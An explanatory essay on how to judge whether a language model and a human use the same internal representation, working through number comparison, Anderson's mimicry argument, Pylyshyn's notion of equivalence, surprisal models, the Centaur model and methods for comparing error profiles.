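# How to Decide Whether a Language Model and a Human Use the Same Representation for the Same Task

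## What would it mean for a model and a person to use the same representation?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models now do many of the tasks that psychologists set for people, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or solving arithmetic problems, and they often give the same answers. But the same answers can be produced in different ways, so matching answers don't establish that a model and a person use the same internal representation of a task. If they do use the same one, experiments on the model can tell psychologists something about a mechanism they cannot examine directly in a person, and findings about people can help predict how the model will behave on new problems. Neither inference is safe if only their answers match.

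Judging which of two numbers is larger is a convenient test case. Three hypothetical systems do this without error for the whole numbers from 1 to 99. The line system places the numbers on a logarithmic scale, where the spacing shrinks as the numbers grow, so that 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1 and 2. It picks the number further along. The digit system compares the tens digits, then the units digits if the tens are equal. The table system looks up the answer in a table with an entry for each of the 9,702 ordered pairs of different numbers.

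There is some evidence that people represent numbers as positions on a line, and some that they represent them digit by digit. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a 1967 finding that people pick the larger of two digits faster when the digits are further apart, which suggests a line. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists experiments in which response times jump at the boundaries between decades and people process tens and units separately. Findings about language models are similarly divided. According to Cacioli, some teams have found logarithmic spacing inside the models, others linear spacing, and others a separate code for each digit.

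"The same representation" can refer to several different relations, so there is more than one defensible answer to which of the three systems share a representation. One could say that the line system and the digit system do, since each forms a code for 47 and a code for 52, whereas the table system has only entries for pairs and no state that stands for how large 47 is. One could also say that none of them do, since a position and a pair of digits are different things.

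### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Numerals are also converted into tokens, and how they are divided varies from model to model. Of the 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 that Cacioli used as test items, Llama-3 receives 25 as single tokens, while Mistral, a model of similar size, receives them digit by digit, so the two models start the same comparison from different tokens.

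A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3 and Mistral both use vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the vector for "bat" may at first contain features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features once attention has brought in information from the word "baseball" earlier in the sentence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the vector at each position to a memory that every component reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary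 and outputs one of the likely tokens.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Researchers looking for a representation of 47 in a transformer look for a pattern of activations at some layer, at the numeral's position or a later position. They can record or overwrite any of these values, which no one can do to a comparable extent in a human brain.

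### Information that nothing uses

Here, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as information about that thing when doing a task. Researchers can easily establish that a state carries information by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read a property off a model's activations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports probes that recover the size of a numeral, on a logarithmic scale, from Mistral's activations. The probes accounted for more than 99.8 per cent of the variance on a test set that mixed ordinary decimals with scientific notation, and about half on numerals from research papers.

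These results show that information about size is present, at least in a noisy form, but not that the model uses it when it compares two numbers. A probe can even succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 activation values with which to fit only 26 numbers, and it scored perfectly at every layer, so its score could not help identify the layers that matter. Millière and Buckner offer an analogy. If someone threw block letters that spell a word into a pond, a sufficiently good instrument might work out the word from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They set out three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories place on a representation: the state must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of getting the feature wrong. A system would meet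 the last condition if it went into its state for 74 when the input was 47, and chose 47 over 52 as a result.

Many claims about language models concern a whole pattern of internal states. For instance, a model's activations for a series of numbers may be arranged in numerical order. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence, meaning that internal states can be paired with outside things so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such correspondences are too easy to find to count as representations on their own, since with enough states and enough ways of pairing them, almost any structure will match almost any other. On this account, whether a correspondence is a representation depends on whether the system exploits it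 in a way that explains the system's success.

Williams divides this condition into two. First, processing in the system must be causally sensitive to the internal relations. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and the order of their hues might by chance mirror some order in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to hue. Second, the match with the outside structure must help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but even if the brain processes the distances between its patterns, the match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies. Place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each active mainly when the animal is in a certain location, are a better candidate. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections, and in several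 models of route planning, the rat can find a short path because those connections match the layout of its surroundings.

An internal structure may match the world only because it matches something else that matches the world, and this is a more serious rival explanation than coincidence. Activations for colour words resemble one another roughly as the colours do, but Williams points out that a model may be relying only on how people use colour words, which has a similar structure. The same problem arises with numbers. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in 500,000 web documents and found that their frequency falls off roughly as a power of their size. A line from small numbers to large ones is therefore also roughly a line from common numerals to rare ones. A system asked which number is larger could often be right by picking the rarer numeral, but it would then be representing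 frequency rather than size. A clear line may also have little effect on the model's answers. The spacing in Cacioli's models was most clearly logarithmic in later layers, where Cacioli used a linear intervention and found hardly any specific influence on comparisons.

A model and a person may give the same answers while succeeding at different tasks. Williams imagines that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. To decide between these descriptions, Williams would ask which outcomes the training process reinforced. Initial training reinforces predicting likely text, while later training on human ratings can reinforce something else. In number comparison, the facts do not change and the true answer is usually also the likely text, so it is easy to overlook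 that a person may be answering a question about quantity while the model continues a document.

### Content, vehicle, format and use

We can work through the disagreement about the three number systems by separating four things that two systems might share. Content is what a state is about. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing neurons or of activations. Format is how the state encodes the content, and use is what the system does with the representation.

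The line system and the digit system overlap in content, since both have states that stand for the number 47, but they differ in format. The content of an entry in the table system is the outcome for one pair. If an engineer built the line system once from living neurons and once on a chip, the two versions would differ only in vehicle. Models and brains also differ in vehicle, so a serious claim that they use the same representation has to concern at least one of the other three items on the list.

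The format of a representation determines which questions are easy to answer. *Mind, Body, World* (Dawson, 2013) illustrates this with a table of the distances between 13 places in the Canadian province of Alberta. The table lists the distance from Edmonton to Fort McMurray, 439 kilometres, but not the compass direction. A statistical technique can turn the distances into a map that shows the direction, but then one has to measure to get a distance. The two formats hold much the same information, but a system would answer some questions faster with one than with the other. Differences in format can therefore be visible in behaviour, even between systems that never make a mistake.

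People may also have more than one format for number. According to the influential triple-code model, which *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) summarises, they hold numbers as digits, as words and as analogue magnitudes (positions on something like the compressed line), each with its own basis in the brain. A language model could match only one of these. Two systems could also have the same internal structure without both using it for the task. Suppose both form the compressed line, but one compares positions on it while the other compares digits and doesn't use the line. They would not share a representation for this task.

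### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

Cognitive scientists have older terms for much of this. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed analysing any information-processing system at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to both minds and models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what would count as an ideal solution. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect, among other things, that the total won't depend on the order in which items are rung up, and such expectations amount to the rules of arithmetic. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures the system uses, and the implementation level concerns how these are physically realised.

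The three number systems agree at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, which includes differences in format and use. A shared objective is little evidence of a shared representation. Most language models share the objective of predicting the next token, yet *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) still treats it as an open question whether any two of them converge on the same linguistic representations.

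The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. Weak equivalence is a low standard. Dawson recounts that psychiatrists used a teletype to interview real patients and PARRY, an early program that simulated a paranoid patient. Forty practising psychiatrists then read the transcripts and did no better than chance at telling the program from the patients, though PARRY based its replies on little more than the user's words and running scores for fear, anger and mistrust.

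Two systems must share the same basic operations to use the same algorithm, because those operations determine what counts as a step. Pylyshyn considers a method for looking up a symbol in a stored list. On a machine that can fetch an item directly by its name, the number of steps is roughly the same however long the list is. On a machine that must move along a tape, an imitation of the same method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of items. An algorithm is therefore well defined only relative to a set of basic operations, which Pylyshyn calls the functional architecture. He concludes that two systems are strongly equivalent only if the effort they need varies with the input in the same way, and that even this is not sufficient.

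It would be surprising if a transformer met this standard in every case. The computational linguist Philip Resnik asks us to imagine aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything that humans have written, and whose brains we can examine. He asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in those brains to correspond to ours. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which defends language models as a subject for linguistics, accepts that the comparison fits the present situation and that we still have to work out how to map such different systems onto each other. A match is still possible, since a common task and common material may lead different learners to the same solution, but the thought experiment shows that we need positive evidence for one.

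Recent arguments about Centaur show how much the answer depends on the standard. Centaur is a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts people's choices in tasks outside its training set better than models designed for those tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, hold it to Pylyshyn's standard by counting the procedure an agent follows as part of its task. In one of the experiments, people choose repeatedly among four options and try to win points. They argue that Centaur instead predicts how a transcript continues, as it does in all 160 experiments. This is a strong argument about what Centaur's task is, for the same reason as the Warsaw example. It is a weaker argument about mechanism, because "predicts the next token" describes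 every language model on every task. Millière and Buckner warn that such a description cannot settle questions about the causal processes inside a model.

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) instead relax the standard. They consider Pylyshyn's strong equivalence neither attainable nor desirable for AI, so they rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a new middle grade.

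| What has to match | Pylyshyn's term | Term in Richardson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the same inputs | Weak equivalence | Weak equivalence |
| Seven features of the process | (none) | Strong equivalence |
| Algorithm and basic operations | Strong equivalence | Hard equivalence |

The seven features describe how a person or machine works on a problem: the solver makes attempts and revises them, returns to the material over time, copes with uncertainty, responds to resistance from the material, judges which problems and moves are worth pursuing, answers to others for its choices, and changes as a result of the work. Richardson and colleagues propose to score people and machines on the same tasks, using think-aloud transcripts for people and logs of steps for machines. In one such task, the wording of a problem implies a single answer, but the problem lacks the information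 to determine one. The scorer records whether the solver notices that the information is missing.

Researchers can measure this grade without knowing either algorithm. It allows for degrees and picks up differences that a comparison of final answers would miss. However, it doesn't measure representation, so two solvers could match on all seven features and still hold the problem in quite different formats. Comparing 47 with 52 is quick and leaves almost no room for revision or for coping with uncertainty, so the line, digit and table systems would come out alike. The dismissal of the older standard also rests on the judgement that a transformer is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain. That judgement is plausible, but a comparison of mechanisms ought to test it. Pylyshyn's sense of "strong" remains the useful one for questions about representation.

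### The problem of grain

Pylyshyn's standard has its own difficulty, because whether two procedures are "the same algorithm" depends on how finely one describes them. The description "takes in two numerals and gives the larger" fits all three number systems and everyone who can count, since a coarse enough description fits any system that succeeds at the task. "Forms a code for each number and compares the codes" excludes the table system. "Places each number on a compressed line and compares the positions" excludes the digit system too. A description that also specifies the exact spacing of the line, the noise in each position and the cells that carry it fits only one individual, perhaps only for a while, so no two brains would match at that level of detail.

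Pylyshyn counts choosing the "level of aggregation", or how large the units of description should be, among the hardest problems that theorists of cognition face. He repeats two warnings from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem solving. If the units are too large, the important processing may happen inside one of them, and the account is true but superficial. If they are too small, each step looks arbitrary because the description no longer shows the plan that explains it.

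Pylyshyn's own remedy is to let the basic operations fix the grain of the analysis. An operation is basic only if it involves no intermediate representational states, so any sign of such a state, whether from thinking aloud, eye movements or errors, shows that the analysis has to go deeper. But he concedes that no evidence of this kind can show that the analysis has gone deep enough, and that what counts as basic depends partly on one's theory. With a transformer, by contrast, engineers know every elementary operation exactly, but Millière and Buckner observe that a complete mathematical description of the network would explain nothing about why it behaves as it does in a particular case. So neither the brain nor the model determines the grain at which to compare them.

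A workable rule is to describe the representation in enough detail to exclude other mechanisms that would also succeed, but not so much that two people who do the task in the ordinary way count as doing different things. For comparing 47 with 52, distinguishing a compressed number line from a pair of digits seems about right. The exact spacing of the line would be too much detail unless people turned out to agree on it. The right level of detail also depends on the task, even within number comparison, since someone comparing 4,738,112 with 4,738,121 will almost certainly go through the digits, whatever they do with smaller numbers.

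"Language models and people share a representation of number" is therefore too vague to be true or false. A testable claim would be that when adults and a given model judge which of two two-digit numerals is larger, both represent the size of each number as a position on a compressed line and compare the positions to answer. This specifies the task, the grain, and the aspects in which the two representations are the same (content, format and use). It leaves open whether they share a vehicle.

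## Can behaviour alone show that two systems represent a task alike?

Suppose that a language model and a group of adults compare two-digit numbers, and that both make more mistakes on 47 and 48 than on 17 and 82. A compressed number line would produce this pattern, but so would a system that stores numbers as digits, if its comparison process were less reliable for numbers that are close together. The shared pattern therefore doesn't show that the model and the adults use the same representation. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson gave a general proof that behavioural data can never single out one representation.

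### Anderson's mimicry argument

In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) addressed a dispute about mental images. One camp held that people who imagine an object use something like a picture, a spatial array of points. The other held that they use propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, and that they use the same code for what they hear and read. Both camps cited experiments. Allan Paivio, for example, asked people which of two things was larger, such as a lamp or a zebra, and found that they answered faster when the sizes differed more. Paivio counted this as evidence for the picture-like code. Anderson objected that a proposition can include a magnitude too, and that neither format predicts the result without a further assumption about how people make the comparison.

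A claim about representation predicts no behaviour by itself. A testable theory also needs an encoding process, E, that turns a stimulus into an internal state; a transformation process, T, that turns one internal state into another; and a decoding process, D, that turns an internal state into a response. An experimenter with only behavioural data observes stimuli, responses and the time between them, and so can only test a representation together with these processes.

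Now suppose someone proposes a second code that keeps every distinction the first code makes. More exactly, a mapping f pairs each state of the first code with its own state in the second, some procedure computes f in reverse (written f⁻¹), and the two codes assign corresponding states to the same stimulus. Then the second code has a process that mimics T. It is f∘T∘f⁻¹, which one reads from right to left: translate the state into the first code, apply T, and translate the result into the second code. If x is any state of the first system, the second system is in state f(x), and

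f(T(f⁻¹(f(x)))) = f(T(x)).

The second system therefore always moves to the state that corresponds to the first system's next state. It applies D∘f⁻¹ to that state, which gives the same response as the first system.

Two machines can give the same answer to 6 + 7 while representing the numbers differently. One holds them in decimal and adds them by the method children learn at school. The other holds them in binary, as 110 and 111. It translates these into decimal, adds them to get 13, and stores the result as 1101, which it translates back to print "13". Someone who saw only the sums and the answers could not tell the machines apart. The binary machine could also add the binary digits directly, carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches two, and still get 1101.

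Anderson describes experiments in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is, say, an R or its mirror image. In the picture model, a person holds the letter as a grid of filled and empty cells, rotates the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compares it with a stored R. In the propositional model, the person holds a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with statements that give the letter's overall orientation. To mimic the rotation, the propositional model only has to change the angle in the orientation statements by a small amount at each step. Anderson considers small changes to a number no more arbitrary than small rotations of a picture.

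### Time, lost information and Anderson's exceptions

The proof needs another assumption if the two systems are to match in speed as well as in their answers, because translation takes time. Anderson assumes that the second system can carry out T faster than the first and can also translate quickly, so that each of its steps takes exactly as long as the corresponding step in the first. Pylyshyn, who was on the propositional side of the dispute, criticised the argument in 1979. This assumption is the most vulnerable to his approach, because he holds that a system's basic operations are fixed, so a theorist may not speed one up or slow another down merely to fit the latest result. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he regards "relative complexity evidence" (evidence about which inputs take more work than others) as the main way to choose between computational theories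 that predict the same behaviour.

Suppose each carry takes the adding machines a little extra time. In decimal, 8 + 4 needs a carry and 5 + 3 does not. In binary, 8 + 4 (1000 + 100) needs no carries and 5 + 3 (101 + 11) needs three. A decimal adder would therefore be slower on 8 + 4, and a binary adder would normally be slower on 5 + 3. The binary machine could imitate the decimal timing, but only by waiting after it finished sums with few carries and rushing through sums with many. Anyone who proposed such a machine would have to explain the delays, and the only available explanation is that a decimal adder would have them.

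Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusions. One of the five fallacies he alleged was the belief that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. The objection matters when one code loses information that the other keeps. For example, a number line might be too coarse to separate 4,738,112 from 4,738,121. A digit system could imitate the line's failures by ignoring the last few digits, but no process could recover the lost difference from the line, so anyone who reliably gets that comparison right is not relying on that line alone. Anderson's own condition on f already excludes such cases, so they don't refute the theorem, but they show that behaviour can establish a minimum set of distinctions that a system must keep.

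Hayes-Roth also objected to treating propositional models as equally credible just because they can account for data that supports picture models. Anderson had anticipated a similar complaint, that one theory predicts a result while the other has to be adapted to fit it afterwards. He answered that the credit for a successful prediction belongs to the representation and its processes together, since the same representation with other processes would have predicted something else. He was right about that, but a successful prediction is still a reason to prefer the pair that made it, unless the rival pair is just as simple.

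Anderson saw three ways to narrow the choice: physiological data, parsimony and efficiency. Observing the brain directly as it operated on pictures or propositions would settle the matter, but he thought the data of the time were much too indirect. For example, studies of brain damage suggested that the right hemisphere is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, yet both could work on propositions and differ only in the procedures they apply. He expected parsimony and efficiency to help decide how many codes people have, but not what those codes are like. Parsimony favours a single code, since one set of laws is simpler than several. Efficiency can favour more than one. The programming language LISP originally had only lists, but programmers later added arrays and strings because lists handled spatial and sequential information so inefficiently. By analogy, Anderson found the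 case for three separate codes in people "quite compelling".

The proof still holds as a point of logic, so even a close behavioural match does not by itself establish that two systems share a format. But the formats that could produce the match are not all equally likely. A system that needs extra steps and invented delays to fit the data is a worse explanation than one whose ordinary timing fits. To judge how much worse, researchers need to know which operations the system performs easily, and psychologists know little about that in people. Researchers can find out much more about a language model because they can record every activation, which is close to the direct observation that Anderson wanted. Behavioural mismatches are also easier to interpret than matches. If two systems respond differently to the same inputs, they must differ in representation or process, and, as Anderson points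 out, a failed prediction refutes every model that makes it.

### Models that agree about the next word

Researchers who study reading face a practical version of Anderson's problem. Many use language models to estimate a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given its context, and then test whether people take longer to read words with high surprisal. They often treat the models as interchangeable. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, on 3,085 sentences that people had completed. For instance, people's top answers after "He hated bees and feared encountering a" were "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest".

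The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92. To see how each model reached them, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used a "logit lens", which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In Pythia, the probabilities of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer, but in GPT-2 and RoBERTa they changed sharply just before the output. They also counted how many of each model's top ten guesses at each layer were real words. In Pythia, the share rose from a very low level and levelled off around layer 10 of 13. In RoBERTa, it started high, fell in the middle layers, where the top guesses were rare character sequences and punctuation, and then recovered. In GPT-2, it stayed fairly high except for a drop at the second-to-last layer.

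If two models differ at some level of detail, at most one of them can be the same as a person at that level. When both predict human behaviour about equally well, we cannot tell from behaviour which one, if either, matches the person. This argument requires a strict standard of sameness. If "the same" only means "similar enough", a person could be similar enough to both models even though the models are not similar enough to each other, just as a village can be within ten miles of two towns that are fifteen miles apart.

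It is less clear how deep the difference between these models goes. The logit lens decodes activations with the model's output matrix. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same matrix to convert incoming tokens into vectors, but Pythia uses a separate one, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues believe that this is why its early layers yield so few words. Pythia's early activations might therefore hold much the same information as GPT-2's in a form the lens cannot decode. Something like Anderson's f would then relate the two, and they would differ in format but not necessarily in content. The models also match people only loosely. The best correlation with human completions was 0.452, for Pythia's final layer, so GPT-2 and Pythia resemble each other far more than either resembles people.

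Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also describe an error in Natural Stories, a collection of texts with people's reading times for each word, which more than 120 papers cite. In the original release, the reading times were shifted by one word, yet researchers had reported that surprisal predicted them well. Slow reading of one word often spills over onto the next, which may explain part of the good fit. Even so, a theory about the effort a particular word requires should have predicted the reading times poorly when they were for the neighbouring word.

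### What Centaur predicts

Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices, is the most ambitious attempt so far to match human behaviour across many tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B and added trainable weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained these on written transcripts of the 160 experiments, and only the tokens that recorded a person's choices counted towards the training objective. Centaur takes in the instructions and everything the person has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response.

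Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Their average scores imply that Centaur gave a probability of about 64 per cent (a geometric mean) to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It kept its lead when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, and when a gambling task had three options instead of two. It also did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

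The team also predicted people's response times, using a regression on how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the possible responses, because people usually take longer when they are less certain. The regression accounted for more of the variance than similar ones based on Llama or the specialised models. But Centaur does about the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one. The link between uncertainty and time comes from the regression rather than from Centaur's processing, so this is not the kind of timing evidence that Pylyshyn had in mind.

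Two different mechanisms can also fit the same choices about equally well, as Binz and colleagues found in one example. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. The team built a short formula that takes a weighted average of two rules, one that counts the favourable ratings and one that follows the most reliable expert. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the formula scored 71.7 and Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 72.5. The formula is simpler, but the choices give no reason to think that people work like one rather than the other.

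### Missing and misleading instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how much Centaur's success depends on the task it reads about. They took the four tasks on which it predicts people best and either removed the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer J, or removed everything except the person's sequence of choices. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the choices. It always predicted best with the original input, so it does make some use of the context.

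Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies instead on statistical regularities, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. Centaur's performance when given only the bare sequences is good evidence for this, at least on the two tasks where it still beat purpose-built models. The order to answer J is harder to interpret. A participant who followed it would press J every time. But Centaur was trained to predict what people do, and the transcript after the order shows someone who often presses other keys. A good predictor would predict that this person will keep ignoring the order, whether or not it understood the instruction.

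This result fits Orr and colleagues' argument that Centaur only continues transcripts, whereas the participants did the experiments. However, their claim that Centaur has a single task depends on how coarsely we describe tasks. If we say that a participant "reads the screen and presses a key", most of the experiments become a single task for people too.

In many experiments, the inputs also differed. Centaur needs a written version of each experiment, while the original may have used pictures or time limits. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) discusses the go/no-go task, in which people respond to some signals and hold back for others, and considers giving participants the same written transcripts that Centaur received. Without such a comparison, a match doesn't quite amount to even weak equivalence.

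Tests further from the training data have produced clear mismatches. *Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Centaur therefore does not hold a list of digits the way human short-term memory does.

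The Centaur team has said little publicly about these criticisms, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that it did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's study before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the wider programme but enough to "shift the burden of proof". Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* reports that Binz had earlier said outside researchers needed to validate the model, which the team had made freely available.

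### Training on human choices as a rival explanation

Even a perfect match between Centaur's choices and people's would be weaker evidence of a shared representation than it looks, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to produce that match. A match supports that conclusion only to the extent that we wouldn't expect it otherwise. A flexible enough network trained to reproduce human choices should match them closely whether or not it represents the task as people do.

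As an extreme example, suppose an engineer gives each of the 9,702 entries in the number-comparison table the error rate that people show on that pair. The table will make more mistakes on 47 and 48 than on 17 and 82, as people do, but it will still have no state that stands for the size of 47. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that comparing outputs can lead to a cognitive system and a non-cognitive one being rated as equivalent. Testing the table on three-digit numbers would reveal the difference, because it has no entries for them, but comparing it with new participants would not, since they would make much the same errors on the same pairs.

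By the same reasoning, Centaur's success with new participants is its weakest evidence about representation, and its success with new tasks is stronger evidence. Still, some of what it learned could transfer to a new task even if it doesn't represent that task as people do. For instance, people probably tend to repeat or alternate responses in most experiments with a long series of choices, so a model that had learned this habit would predict their choices better even in experiments it had never seen. A better test would look for an effect that depends on the new task's content and that such habits could not produce.

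Training on more detailed measurements does not solve the problem. Richardson and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on both people's answers and measures of how they carry out a task. The model became more like people on the tasks used for training but improved little on new ones. Training can therefore produce a match in process, just as it can produce a match in choices.

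All language models learn from human writing, so this rival explanation can never be ruled out entirely. Their training text contains people's judgements and mistakes, and probably descriptions of many classic experiments. But learning from such text is very different from learning from the recorded choices of 60,000 participants. Llama was not trained on Binz and colleagues' data, yet it came within about a percentage point of the specialised models. It matches people less closely than Centaur does, but its match is harder to attribute to training. However, Llama could also extrapolate from each person's earlier choices.

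## What does a matching pattern of errors and difficulty show?

Two people who both score 90 per cent on an arithmetic test may have missed entirely different questions. A sensitivity profile is more informative than an accuracy score because it shows how a system's accuracy, errors or response times change as features of the task vary, for example as two numbers get closer together. Two systems' profiles can differ at any point, and each difference counts against the claim that the systems work in the same way. Anderson's proof still applies, but a rival account that assumes a different format needs more adjustments to fit a more detailed profile.

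### What each number system would find difficult

If each position on the line system's logarithmic scale is slightly noisy, the difficulty of comparing a and b depends on their distance on that scale, |ln a − ln b|. The distance is 0.182 for 10 and 12 but only 0.022 for 90 and 92, so comparing 10 with 12 should be far easier, even though both pairs differ by two. The distance is almost the same for 69 and 71 (0.029) as for 71 and 73 (0.028), so these comparisons should be about equally hard.

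A system that compares the tens digits first, and the units only if the tens match, should take longer to compare 71 with 73 than 69 with 71, even though both pairs differ by two. Its response times should therefore jump where the tens digit changes. A system that compares tens and units at the same time should show the opposite jump. It should be slower on 69 and 71 because the larger number has the smaller units digit, so the two comparisons conflict.

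| Pair | Log distance | Line system | Tens first, then units | Tens and units together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0.182 | Easy | Two steps | No conflict |
| 90 and 92 | 0.022 | Hard | Two steps | No conflict |
| 69 and 71 | 0.029 | Hard | One step | Conflict |
| 71 and 73 | 0.028 | Hard | Two steps | No conflict |

The table system predicts neither pattern. If every entry is equally quick to look up and equally reliable, no pair is harder than any other.

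The informative pairs have the same log distance but differ in how their digits relate. An experimenter would learn little from random pairs. Most of them are far apart and differ in the tens digit, so they would be easy for the line system and both digit systems.

### What people find difficult

People show the main effects that a compressed number line predicts. They compare two numbers faster when the numbers are further apart (the distance effect) and more slowly when the numbers are larger on average (the size effect). *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) combines these into a ratio effect, in which people compare two numbers faster as the ratio of the larger to the smaller rises.

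These effects are too common to be strong evidence of a shared representation. *Congruency and distance effects vary* notes that the distance effect also occurs in many other species and when people compare sets of dots. It also appears in networks trained on images, which have no language. Almost any system that compares noisy magnitudes will produce it.

The unit-decade compatibility effect is more specific. People are slower and make more errors when comparing 47 with 62 than when comparing 42 with 57. Both pairs differ by 15, but in the first pair the smaller number has the larger units digit. According to *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines*, the experimenters matched the two types of pair on both plain and logarithmic distance, so a number line alone doesn't explain the result. Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2004), in *On the perceptual generality of the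 unit decade compatibility effect*, therefore called the effect inconsistent with a single mental number line.

The effect is also evidence against the idea that people compare the tens first and stop there if they differ. Someone who did this would never reach the units in either pair. If they found close digits harder to compare, they would even do better on 47 and 62 (tens digits 4 and 6) than on 42 and 57 (4 and 5). So people must be processing the units even when they don't need them. Sumalvico and Nuerk, in *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, pooled 63 studies and found a large average effect (η² = 0.37, where η² is a share of the variance in responses), though its size varied strongly with the design and the participants.

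People show both distance and compatibility effects, so some psychologists favour a hybrid model, which *Sex Differences in Number Magnitude Processing Strategies* describes as processing the whole number and its individual digits in parallel. The claim that adults compare two-digit numbers only by their positions on a compressed number line is therefore probably wrong, or at least incomplete. A language model that behaved exactly as that claim predicts would match the compressed-line account better than it matched people.

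Language models' judgements also show traces of both codes. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) modelled language models' judgements of how similar two numbers are, using the numerical distance between them and the number of character edits that turn one numeral into the other. Logarithmic distance fitted the judgements better than the plain difference. But judging similarity is a different task from choosing the larger number, and a system could use a number line for the first and digits for the second.

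### How to compare two profiles

The simplest method is to sort the items into categories, average each system's error rate within each category, and correlate the averages. This is a weak test. If pairs of numbers are sorted into five bands by the distance between them, the averages of any two systems that improve steadily with distance will correlate highly, however much the systems disagree about the pairs within a band. Correlating error rates over single items is a stricter test, because a high correlation also requires the systems to agree about which pairs within a band are hard.

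For individual right and wrong answers, researchers can calculate how often two systems agree beyond what their accuracy predicts. Suppose a model and a person each answer 90 of 100 items correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of items and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. If they in fact agree on 92 per cent, a standard measure, Cohen's kappa, is

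κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

Here the two systems make ten errors each and share six of them, whereas their accuracy alone predicts one shared error. Most of their 92 per cent raw agreement comes from both being good at the task. A kappa of 0 means that they agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same items.

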